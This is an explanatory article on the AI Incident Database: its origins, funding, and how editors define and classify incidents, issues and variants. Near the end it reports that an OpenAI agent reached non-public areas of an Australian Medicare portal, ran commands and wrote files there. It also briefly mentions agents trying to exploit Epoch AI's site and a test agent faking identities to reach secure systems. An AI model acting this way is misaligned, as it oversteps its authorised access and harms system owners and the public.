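# The AI Incident Database and its definition of an "AI incident"

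## What is the AI Incident Database, and how does it work?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public archive of events in which AI systems reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document. Human editors decide whether it describes an incident and file it under a numbered record. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, launched the archive in November 2020 at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database.

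*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The harm is "alleged" because editors record what public sources report and do not rule on whether each claim is true. The definition's wording has changed since 2020, and editors now keep a second category, "issue", for alleged harms that have not yet occurred or come to light.

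The database's purpose has stayed the same. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a common record of them. The paper, written for the 2021 IAAI conference on applied AI, gives the example of a risk officer at a social network that is about to add automatic translation. The officer searches for "translate" and finds Incident 72, in which software translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them" and the user was arrested. The officer cannot make the translation software reliable, but can at least insist that the site label machine translations.

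### The two models

McGregor took the idea for the AIID from aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a searchable database in which each entry combines the facts of a flight (time, place, weather, aircraft) with the investigators' report. In aviation, an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident is a case where the risk of an accident rose substantially. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns one of them. The AIID did not keep this distinction and uses "incident" for both.

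McGregor reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and credits part of the decline to the industry's habit of studying its own failures. It is hard to say how large a part, since safety systems and training also improved over those decades.

The second model is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed computer security flaw its own number. It held 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. The numbers let vendors, researchers and companies' security teams be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Other people can then add information about each numbered flaw, such as a severity score. AI had nothing comparable in 2020. A few individuals kept lists of AI failures on Google Docs and GitHub, and a reader looking for a particular kind of problem had to page through the links.

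The AIID copied the numbering almost directly. It could copy much less of the aviation model, because US law requires airlines and others in the industry to report accidents and incidents, and AI developers had no such duty when the AIID began. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some reporting, but only of the most serious or safety-critical cases. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would voluntarily pool their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this has not happened as the founders hoped, and gives liability as the main reason. If a company records how its product hurt someone, a plaintiff's lawyers can demand that record as evidence. Governments are used to gathering data on security flaws, but collecting data that could increase powerful firms' liabilities is politically harder. AIID editors therefore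 work mostly from what journalists, courts, regulators and researchers publish, without the direct access to evidence that crash investigators have.

### The first collection

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in late 2018. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, McGregor (2026) explains why the database's entries are called "incidents" rather than something else. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" do not describe events, and "crash" and "recall" are too specific.

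The first entries came largely from people who had been keeping informal lists. The launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, thanks Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall, Charlie Pownall and a group at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), among others. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, Yampolskiy and Olsson supplied a starting set of links. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, searched Google for keywords from those links and read the promising results on the first three pages. Yoon kept pages with good information about the event, as well as other incidents found along the way. The collection excluded cases that were hypothetical or academic, or that had caused no real harm.

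Anyone could repeat this method, but its results depended heavily on its starting point. If neither Yampolskiy nor Olsson had listed a kind of failure, it had few ways to enter the database, and failures that no journalist or researcher had written about could not enter it at all. The methodology page states this second limit and says the contents should be treated as "public incidents".

### From report to incident ID

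On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, on its first day of service, swerved away from a large oncoming vehicle and struck a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city posted a notice suspending the service, and the notice now appears on the home page of the AI Incident Database as a report attached to Incident 1825.

Under the procedure that Atherton and McGregor set out, a submitter enters a source document through a web form, giving its address, published title, author, date and full text, without menus and advertisements. The text must keep the source's exact wording because the report serves as evidence. The submitter also marks the report as describing an incident or an issue. The incident ID field holds the event's existing number if the event is already in the archive, and stays blank if the event is new so that an editor can open a new record. To check for an existing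 record, editors search by place, company, system and any distinctive phrase in the source.

The editors write the entry for each incident ID themselves. They give it a title, a date (the event's rather than the article's, where possible), and a description of what happened in a paragraph of about 500 characters. They also enter who built the system, who was using it, who suffered or nearly suffered harm, and which technologies were involved. The editors' title for Incident 1825 is about a bus hitting a wall, while the heading of the Toyooka notice is about the suspension of a trial service.

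Later documents about the same crash, such as the city's announcement of a cause or a newspaper investigation, would go under incident 1825 as new reports and would not increase the number of incidents. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. When a regulator later opens an inquiry, the database adds the regulator's notice to the original record. Without this rule, a widely covered event would look like dozens of events, and every lawsuit would count as a new harm.

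McGregor had further reasons for wanting many reports under one incident number. Incident 3, which covers the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports in 2020. People disagreed about how much the aircraft's technology was to blame and how much human error was, and 18 reports preserve that disagreement better than one would. They also contain more of the words people might search for. McGregor also suggested that the number of reports could serve as a rough gauge of public interest, since heavily reported incidents tend to be "more damaging, more sensational, or both". Because an incident may draw many reports only for being sensational, the number shouldn't be read as a measure of severity.

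In 2020, incidents in the database had no titles. McGregor reasoned that descriptions change as facts come out, and that companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on what to call each event. The reluctance to use titles came from the organisation that housed the project. Editors now write titles, often using "reportedly" and "allegedly".

### Several classification schemes and no official one

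Technology companies fund the Partnership on AI, and its board is split between corporate partners and civil society organisations. McGregor illustrates the consequences with an example from 2018, when Google released a dataset and a competition meant to reduce bias in image-recognition software. One of the Partnership's working groups briefly considered endorsing the project but could not, because members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. Given that disagreement, the Partnership was unlikely to settle on one official list of the kinds of AI harm.

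McGregor separated the facts that every side could accept from the judgements that they could not. Each report has a title, source, author, dates and incident number. Anything more contentious belongs in a taxonomy, or classification scheme. Each taxonomy is stored separately in the database and has its own owner. A fairness campaign could tag incidents under one scheme and a business consultancy under another, and a reader could filter by either or both. The Partnership would host all the taxonomies without endorsing any. CVE similarly supplies the identifier and leaves the analysis to others.

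Outsiders, including CSET and the researcher Nikiforos Pittaras, have contributed taxonomies for classifying the database's records. McGregor announced the first taxonomy in July 2021, according to the index of posts on the AI Incident Database blog. Other groups classify the records on their own sites. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses large language models to sort AIID reports along five taxonomies, and its makers have tested whether eight such models classify as consistently as expert human reviewers.

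A drawback of this arrangement is that a question such as "how many incidents involved discrimination?" has no single official answer, because the answer depends on whose tags one uses. The AIID must still decide for itself which records to include. Since every scheme starts from the same records, that decision is already a partial classification that all of them share.

### Who runs it and who pays

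The project outgrew the Partnership within about a year and a half. On 29 March 2022, the Responsible AI Collaborative (2022) advertised for founding staff, explaining that the database had formed this new organisation after a fivefold increase in funding. Schwartz reported in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (2022) that the non-profit had filled the posts by July with people in California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. In February 2024, the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes, took on development of the software, while the Collaborative remained steward of the data. The Collaborative's board described this partnership in *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (Responsible AI Collaborative, 2024).

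The AI Incident Database has a small staff. McGregor is executive director, and Patrick Hall, Heather Frase and Kristian Hammond are the voting members of the board. The database's "About" page lists only two incident editors: McGregor and Daniel Atherton. Atherton, the lead editor, has a doctorate in English and also teaches at Georgetown. Anyone can submit incidents, but in the page's table of contributors, Atherton is credited with 902 new incidents, roughly half of the archive. Anonymous submitters come next with 156, followed by Khoa Lam, a former editor, with 93.

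Funding has come from several organisations. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended $100,000 for maintaining the database. The Collaborative also won an award from the Mozilla Technology Fund, and the Digital Safety Research Institute provides what the "About" page calls "substantial support". A Mozilla Foundation profile describes staff and volunteers debating whether a viral fake picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket amounted to harm or was only a joke.

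None of this funding is steady, and costs have been rising. McGregor (2026) reports in *Funding the AIID* that the archive had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and that visitors downloaded enough data that November to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor doubts that philanthropy suits routine maintenance and is looking instead to firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services. One of them, Trustible, leads a one-year sponsorship trial. Sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". It is reassuring that these are not the companies whose products the archive covers, but firms that sell protection against AI failures have a commercial interest in how those failures are portrayed.

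### Growth

Shortly after the launch, McGregor told the newsletter The Batch that the database held 1,174 articles covering 77 incidents (*Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*). By September 2024, it held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). In May 2026, McGregor counted 6,173 reports.

The average incident had about 15 reports at the start and about four by 2024. The early collection covered a few famous cases in depth, as one would expect from Yoon's searches, and the editors have since added many events that drew far less coverage.

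Incident numbers are the best guide to the latest figures. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) logged Incidents 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025, about a hundred in three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 more for May to July 2026, ending at Incident 1618. By 16 November 2026, the newest record on the home page was Incident 1828, in which AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI. The highest number slightly overstates the total if editors have retired some IDs as duplicates, but growth has clearly sped up. The archive took almost four years to pass 750 incidents and has added roughly a thousand in the two years since. Some of that rise reflects where the editors chose to look. For example, a cluster of Kosovo records was added in mid-2026 after Atherton noticed fake election videos there and decided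 to work backwards through the local press.

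## How did the definition change, and why was "issue" added?

The database opened without a formal definition. In the November 2020 preprint, McGregor describes incidents only as "intelligent system failures experienced in the real world". This description covers a failure that hurt nobody, but arguably not a fake video that worked as its maker intended.

Three more wordings appeared within a few months, and they differ on how close to harm an event had to come. The Partnership on AI's launch announcement mentions only systems that "caused safety, fairness, or other real-world problems". According to Vice's *This Database Is Finally Holding AI Accountable*, published before the end of January 2021, the website covered emotional and financial harm as well as physical harm, whether the victim was a person, an animal or the environment. It counted events that had done such harm and also those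 that only "had the potential to cause" it. Almost any AI system has the potential to cause harm, so this wording, read literally, hardly excludes anything. The definition in the published version of McGregor's paper falls between these two. It counts an event as an AI incident if an AI system did harm in the real world or "very nearly caused" it.

Today's "harm or near harm" comes from that last wording. For a fuller account, McGregor cites a 2020 "Researcher Guide" written with Zachary Arnold of CSET, and the wording probably came from their joint work. The AI Incident Database's *About* page still credits Arnold with "significant contributions to the incident criteria". McGregor (2021) notes in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that Arnold also helped build CSET's scheme for classifying the records.

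Aviation has clear definitions, but computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about what artificial intelligence is. In *Defining an "AI Incident"*, the AI Incident Database therefore promises "an adaptive criteria", under which editors accept or reject reports by a set of rules that grows over time. On its *About* page, the project asks people to submit events even when in doubt, so that it can work towards shared criteria. Vice reported that in its early days the site preferred to admit doubtful cases rather than reject them.

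The early collection was correspondingly mixed. Incident 34, for example, is about Amazon's Alexa assistant responding to television commercials. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, CSET's annotators reviewed 100 of the early incidents and found that harm had occurred in 41 and nearly occurred in 15. They could not tell whether harm had occurred in the other 44. They rated the harm in 46 cases as negligible, meaning a minor, easily fixed inconvenience or expense. Many doubtful cases evidently got in, even though Yoon's original search was meant to exclude those without real harm.

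### Incident 3 and the meaning of "AI"

The early editors also read "AI" broadly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* is titled "Crashes with Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS)". MCAS was flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. The Japanese version of the record, *インシデント 3*, describes a crash into the sea that killed 189 people after faulty sensor data made the system repeatedly lower the nose. It lists Boeing as both developer and deployer of the AI system.

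MCAS did not learn from data, as most of what people now call AI does. It followed rules that engineers had written. The database's definition of AI nonetheless took in "symbolic systems and deterministic algorithms", The Batch reported in 2020, with the 737 MAX software as its example. (A deterministic algorithm always gives the same output for the same input.)

There is a reasonable case for this, because an engineer designing a self-driving car can learn from an aircraft whose software relied on faulty sensor data, whether or not that software used machine learning. But it is then hard to decide which automated systems to exclude. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, runs a news monitor that also labels MCAS an AI system. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) explains that MCAS makes automated decisions based on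 sensor data, which is also true of a thermostat.

Incident 3 also covers two crashes of 737 MAX aircraft, which together killed 346 people. At the time, the database had no way to record the second crash as a separate event that repeated the first.

### The backlog and the two tiers

By late 2022 the archive held more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports. Its review queue had also filled with submissions that did not meet the incident criteria but that the editors thought worth keeping. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second category, the "issue", for these submissions. They defined an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated", and an issue as "an alleged harm by an AI system" that is "yet to occur or be detected".

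After the paper was published, the definition of an incident added the word "alleged" and replaced "caused" with "implicated". Under the old wording, an editor who accepted a report was in effect agreeing that an AI system had caused harm or nearly done so. Now that the definition says "alleged", the editor needs only a source that makes the claim. "Implicated" is weaker than "caused" and allows for an AI system that was one cause among several, which suits disputed cases such as the Boeing crashes.

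The new definition still required an event, the same requirement that had kept the backlog out. McGregor and colleagues took their solution partly from computer security, which separates a leak of private data from the software flaw that makes a leak possible. Companies that use the flawed software can fix it before any data leaks. An AI issue is meant to give a similar early warning.

They also point to aviation's separate tiers for accidents and incidents. This parallel is looser because both of those tiers record events, whereas an AI issue need not involve one. But aviation does show that each tier can carry its own legal duties. They say US operators must always report accidents but must report incidents only when an authority demands it, a narrower duty than the AI Incident Database's methodology page describes. They expected governments to start requiring reports of AI incidents, and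 each government to draw the boundary in a different place. A lower tier could then encourage companies to disclose a problem first and classify it later, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties.

In a blog post of 9 December 2022 with the same title as the paper, McGregor and colleagues announced that readers could now search issue reports, either separately or together with incidents. One of their examples of an issue was a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that could reportedly press charges "with 97% accuracy". They did not count the story as an incident, even though they called the harm "inevitable", because the harm had not happened yet.

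An article about deepfakes and online dating failed for a different reason: "We lack a specific example." Somebody had quite possibly already lost money or been deceived this way, but the article did not identify a case. A report can therefore be classified as an issue because its author left out a specific example.

### The checkpoint reports

The main example in the 2022 paper is harder to classify. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors held the reports back because they knew of no case in which a system had misidentified a Palestinian. If one came to light, they could open an incident and attach all the reports to it.

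One can argue that they had no need to wait, because the existence of the system already affects Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. On this view, a system that recognised everybody correctly would do just as much harm.

McGregor and colleagues set out this argument and then raise a problem about causation. To count as an incident, a harm had to be one that would not have happened without the AI system. But Palestinians might also argue that the people running the checkpoints would keep harming them even if the cameras were removed. In that case, the presence of facial recognition might not qualify as an incident.

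This objection works better against some of the alleged harms than others. Soldiers can stop people, question them and turn them back without any software. But a privacy complaint may be about the scanning and matching of faces, which would end if the system were removed. Waiting for a misidentification is also a practical problem, because the forces that operate the system are best placed to know about its errors and have little reason to publish them.

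An issue category lets the editors publish the reports without deciding who is right, which is better than leaving them in a queue that few people read. Somebody researching facial recognition can find the reports, and they remain available if a misidentification later comes out.

Filing the reports as issues isn't neutral, though, because it treats the harm as one that has not yet occurred or come to light. Anyone who thinks the cameras already violate Palestinians' rights would deny that. The decision to hold the reports back also fits poorly with the December blog post, according to which the choice between incident and issue usually "turns on whether someone is alleging" that the case meets the stricter criteria. By that rule, a report that directly accused the system of violating people's rights would seem to be a candidate for an incident, if it could overcome the objection about causation.

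### Variants and the numbering scheme

The same checkpoints could also produce too many incidents. If every misidentification became public and needed its own record, the editors would soon run out of time, and so would the people who classify and investigate the records.

McGregor and colleagues introduced the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes and intelligent systems as one already on file, and with similar harms. In a second misidentification at the checkpoints, the same technology, used for the same purpose, would fail in the same way and harm the same population. The editors could record it under the first incident with much less work. The second 737 MAX crash would probably also have qualified as a variant.

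The authors were also thinking of text and image generators such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which can produce thousands of similar failures that nobody reports. The number of incidents in the database had more than doubled during 2022, to slightly over 400, and in the blog post they expected the growth curve "to soon become vertical" as companies released generative models. They hoped a large collection of inputs that had led to harmful outputs could serve as a safety test for later systems, and they planned to start with bad generated text.

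Grouping events in this way makes it harder to cite a particular one. The paper therefore proposed a longer identifier with three parts: the body that issued the number, the incident and the variant. Under this scheme, "AIID:900.2" would refer to variant 2 of the AIID's Incident 900. A plain "900" would still mean the original event, so existing citations would keep working. The authors included the prefix because they expected countries to build their own databases and wanted all of them to be able to share records without confusing their numbers.

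The AIID does not appear to have adopted the scheme. The blog post called it "planned". Two years later, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* described variants as "proposed" by the database and cited incidents by their plain numbers. Current records, such as Incident 1825, also have plain numbers. But Atherton and McGregor still include the concept of a variant among the core terms of their October 2026 guide.

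### What changed after 2022

The guide keeps the basic structure of the 2022 definitions, with several changes of wording.

| Part of the definition | McGregor and colleagues, 2022 | Atherton and McGregor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident: who or what suffers the harm | Not stated | "people, property, or the environment" |
| Issue: what has not yet occurred or come to light | Harm | Harm or near harm |
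| Variant: AI system | Same | Same |
| Variant: causes | Same | "substantially similar" |
| Variant: harms | "similar" | "substantially similar" |

The definitions of "incident" and "issue" had reached their present form by 2024, when *Lessons for Editors* gave both. The list of who or what can suffer harm partly restores the wording that Vice quoted at the launch, with property in place of animals. It also brings the AIID closer to the policy definitions that came out in 2024, which, according to the paper, require harm to people, rights, property or the environment. The AIID's list leaves out rights, though the privacy argument about the checkpoints was about rights. The omission may matter little in practice, since the guide elsewhere counts interference with civil liberties as a harm.

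It is less clear what "near harm" adds to the definition of an issue. The term makes sense for a close call that nobody has noticed. But a near harm that has not yet occurred is hard to tell apart from a harm that has not yet occurred, because anything that might nearly hurt somebody might also hurt them.

The test for variants became looser on causes and, if anything, slightly stricter on harms. The looser test for causes suits the evidence editors have. Reports of crashes involving the same model of self-driving car often lack the technical details that would distinguish one crash from another, according to *Lessons for Editors*. An editor with only a news article can seldom establish that two crashes had the same cause, but can often judge that the causes look similar.

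In the 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to link two events as "related incidents" instead of grouping them if the editors do not know which system was involved in one of the events, or if the mechanisms differ substantially. Editors may also give a repeated event its own full record when grouping would hide a distinct actor, place, institutional response or piece of history.

The AIID and the OECD were influencing each other by 2022, when the Responsible AI Collaborative was advising an OECD working group on a similar two-tier scheme. The OECD chose "hazard" for its lower tier. In 2024, *Lessons for Editors* predicted that "hazard" would become the dominant term, since people who work on product safety already used it, and said that the AIID would be "harmonizing" its issues with the OECD's hazards. But the October 2026 guide still calls the category "issue" and uses "hazard"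 only to explain it, for instance where Atherton and McGregor tell submitters to choose "Issue" for "a hazard or concern without a qualifying event". Renaming the category would not have been enough to align the two schemes, because the OECD treats near misses as hazards and the AIID treats them as incidents.

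## How do editors decide what counts as an incident today?

The AIID's editors work from the second version of the database's guide, which Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026. The guide has them ask five questions about a new source:

1. Does it describe a specific event?
2. Does it identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
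5. Is the evidence adequate?

An incident should meet all five rules, but editors may depart from them where applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence.

### The event and the AI system

An event can be a single occurrence or a series that an editor can trace. A general risk, a trend or a complaint about a product is not enough. A coordinated campaign can count as one event if the same people ran it with the same tools and aim. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists one such campaign as Incident 1275, in which scammers impersonating Australian government services reportedly sent more than 270,000 emails.

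For the second question, editors need a source showing that AI played a part, but the source does not have to name the model. Atherton and McGregor define AI by capabilities that people associate with human intelligence, such as prediction, perception and the use of language. An "AI system" is the whole arrangement in which those capabilities matter, and it can include sensors, written rules, human operators and an organisation's routines. The definition depends on what a system does, not on how engineers built it or whether a company calls it "AI", so it does not clearly exclude rule-based software like the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS.

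### The but-for test

For the third question, editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. If so, the event is not an AI incident. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employees' data because of ordinary mistakes in access control. The company was collecting the data for AI, but no AI caused the exposure, so the event is out of scope.

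An event can count as an incident even if the AI system was not the main cause and did not malfunction. For example, a fraudster can use a voice-cloning tool that works as intended to steal money from someone.

The words "in substantially the same way" make the test easier to pass. Without the cloned voice, the fraudster might have robbed the same person by text message, but the loss would have happened in a different way, so the AI still counts as a cause. The wording also weakens the 2022 objection about causation at the Israeli checkpoints, at least for complaints about face scanning.

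Almost any use of AI changes how a harm comes about, so editors have to decide which changes are substantial. They accepted Incident 1275, a scam involving fake government emails, though it is a doubtful case. According to the AI Incident Database, security analysts reportedly found that the scammers used AI to write convincing messages and evade detection. But criminals were sending emails like these long before they had chatbots, and this campaign might have looked much the same without AI.

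### Harm and near harm

Atherton and McGregor recognise many kinds of harm, including injury, psychological harm, financial loss, reputational damage, interference with civil liberties, and harm to institutions or the environment. The harm need not be severe. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, as can a faulty court filing that a lawyer later corrects. A user's annoyance does not qualify, and neither does a product failure by itself.

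Editors classify an event as a near harm only if the AI system helped create a chain of events that could easily have led to harm, and something independent of the system broke the chain. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, editors treat the event as a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

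This is sensible because some safeguards trip constantly, and an archive that recorded every occasion would fill up with reports of machines working as designed. But the two robots may have had the same fault, and an engineer building a third would want to know about both cases.

It can also be hard to say what is independent of the system, because the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators. A safety driver who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car is not part of the software, but is part of the company's arrangement for keeping the car safe. The near-harm rule alone does not determine whether this event is an incident. Editors would probably record it anyway, since Atherton and McGregor say elsewhere that an unsafe manoeuvre by such a car is ordinarily an incident.

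### Evidence and the word "alleged"

For the fifth question, editors need at least one source that supports the essential facts. Atherton and McGregor prefer to start from a public document such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. Editors can use a social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

Editors try to show how firmly the public evidence supports each claim, because they do not rule on whether the source is right. The guide sets the wording for this. A claim in a pending lawsuit gets "allegedly" or "reportedly". If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the title can state the finding directly. If a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, editors still describe the wrongdoing as alleged.

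Editors judge a source by whether it is independent, how specific it is, and how close its author was to the event. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the record. An entry in the database therefore means that an apparently credible source has made a claim that, if true, describes an AI incident.

### Incident, issue or out of scope

The same AI error can be an incident or not, depending on what people do with it. If a chatbot invents a legal citation and a lawyer catches it in a private draft, Atherton and McGregor normally regard it as a product error or an issue. If the lawyer files it in court, it becomes an incident because the judge and the other parties have to deal with it. Similarly, in Incident 1193, Deloitte gave the Australian government a $439,000 report that allegedly contained invented references and a made-up legal quotation,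 then issued a corrected version and a partial refund.

The rule for drafts is a little inconsistent with the rule for near harms, because the lawyer who checks a draft is outside the software, like the worker who cuts the robot's power. The guide counts it as a near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer. Watching for fraud is a normal part of banking, just as checking drafts is a normal part of legal work, so routine checking doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is how far things had gone, since the scammer had already deceived the customer, while the false citation had not left the lawyer's office.

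The AIID generally treats a report of a security flaw as an issue. The flaw becomes an incident when attackers use it, or when they try to use it on a real target and only a failed step or an outside intervention prevents harm. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to treat every blocked probe as a near harm. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) classes a flaw as an incident even though nobody had confirmed an attack; under the AIID's rule it would be an issue.

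Editors normally leave out errors that stay inside a test, but tests do not always stay contained. The AI Incident Database has a record for a 2026 cyber test in which an AI agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems, according to Reuters.

A service outage is usually neither an incident nor an issue. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to use scale as a substitute for harm, so thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline don't by themselves make the outage an incident. It could be one if it interrupted emergency care or caused a material financial loss.

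Some older records would probably fail these tests. The database's *Services Australia* page includes Incident 523, from 2023, in which a *Guardian* journalist used AI-generated audio of their own voice, along with their customer number, to get into their own account at Centrelink, the Australian welfare service. The journalist exposed a serious weakness without robbing anyone, and the guide now presumes that such demonstrations are not incidents. Atherton and McGregor apply the current rules to new records and to old ones under active revision, and want any wider clean-up to be a planned project. For now, the archive contains records that editors admitted under different standards.

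### An example: the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public areas of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database lists the breach as Incident 1707. The breach also qualifies as an incident under the five questions, although the fourth requires some argument.

**Was there a specific event?** Yes, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, puts the breach at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. The AIID dates it to 18 June, which was still the date in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before turning to the Medicare portal.

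The event involved an **identifiable AI system**, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The editors have tagged it with the general class "AI agent systems", which is enough to identify it.

**Did the system play a causal role?** The agent sent the requests, so this intrusion would not have happened without it. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an entrance that required no login. If the agent only followed those directions, the government's configuration was a large part of the cause. The agent would still pass the but-for test, because the test allows for other causes.

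**Was there harm?** Martin's finding matters more here, because it is hard to see what harm an agent does by reading pages that are open to everyone. But OpenAI's security team described something more serious in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. In passages quoted by Information Age, the team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file and read it back. Martin had suggested that the files written to the server might be charts that the portal generated automatically, but a test file does not fit that explanation well. The agency's security staff also confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. The evidence favours a real intrusion, although neither side had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote.

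No patient appears to have been harmed. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that nobody was believed to have lost personal information to the agent at that stage. OpenAI also reported no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept its access. The case for harm rests on the guide's rule that actual unauthorised access is enough for a security event. Consistent with this, the AI Incident Database lists the government, Services Australia, the portal and "information security" among the harmed parties, but not patients. It would be harder to call the breach a near harm, because something outside the system would need to have stopped the agent partway.

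The evidence was adequate. OpenAI itself notified the government, and White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament. The guide allows editors to state an admitted event directly, but they have kept "reportedly" in the incident's title, which is reasonable while people dispute how the agent got in.

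However, AIID editors could not have recorded this incident for about three months, because the evidence came late. Information Age found that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September. Albanese announced the breach later that month.

### Four difficulties

The Medicare breach happened on a particular morning, but some cases have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* lists this as one of four features that make cases harder to judge, along with repetition, harm spread across society, and facts that nobody can establish.

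The paper's example of unclear dates is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Incident 101, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The end of the harm is just as hard to date, since many children went into foster care as a result.

Atherton and McGregor give an order of preference for dating an incident. Editors use the date of the harmful event or, if the harm is ongoing, the date it first occurred, such as the earliest documented discriminatory decision. If they cannot establish either, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, failing that the date of the first public report, and finally the publication date of their main source. Editors can therefore always assign a date, but it marks only the start of the harm, and the earliest documented decision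 may come well after the first actual one.

Editors must also choose between one record for the whole scandal and a record for each family. The guide allows both a broad record and narrower ones within it, if each narrower event has its own documentation and is useful to people searching the archive. Editors judge how useful it must be.

Variants are one way to handle repeated cases. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors not to open a separate record for every post, image or transaction in a campaign. The harm threshold excludes many other cases, since a wrong answer that nobody relies on is not normally an incident. The resulting records vary greatly in size. The 270,000 scam emails count as one incident, and so does a single court filing with a false citation.

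#### Harm to society

The guide differs most from earlier practice in how it treats harms spread across society. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more material about election fraud to the users who were already most sceptical of the election. *Lessons for Editors* acknowledges that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed. The danger is to society, if polarised political debate is a harm in itself. In 2024, the AIID chose to index such cases as incidents, although they were perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

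Atherton and McGregor are stricter. They say that if a source presents only an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity, editors should treat it as an issue until somebody can identify the underlying incidents. Society can still be the victim. Editors can list "epistemic integrity", for example, when an event damages a particular audience's ability to tell what is true. But they need a bounded episode, such as a particular deployment with traceable decisions.

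It is unclear whether Incident 348 would qualify today. An editor could argue for including it because it concerns one platform and one election, and researchers can trace recommendations to particular users. Another could object that the finding is a disparity between groups of users, and that no single recommendation did identifiable damage. The objection seems closer to the guide's wording.

The stricter rule has a practical reason behind it, since without a bounded event, editors cannot easily tell when the harm happened, whom it affected, or whether a second study describes the same harm or a new one. But some harms are visible only in aggregate, and "issue" is an odd label for a harm that a sound statistical study has already found. If few such harms are filed as incidents, that may be due more to the filing rule than to their rarity.

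#### Facts that nobody can recover

Some facts exist but are not public, as was true of the Medicare agent's logs when Martin wrote. Others can never be known, because the operator didn't record them or somebody destroyed the records. *Lessons for Editors* puts causation in this second group, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. Even compulsory reporting would not make all of these facts available.

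The 2024 paper acknowledged that the AIID's core editing method did not explicitly address such uncertainty and left it to the outside classification schemes. Atherton and McGregor now let editors attribute a doubtful claim to its source, leave a field without a name, or explain a difficult choice in a short note. Editors applying the but-for test also only have to judge what would "probably" have happened.

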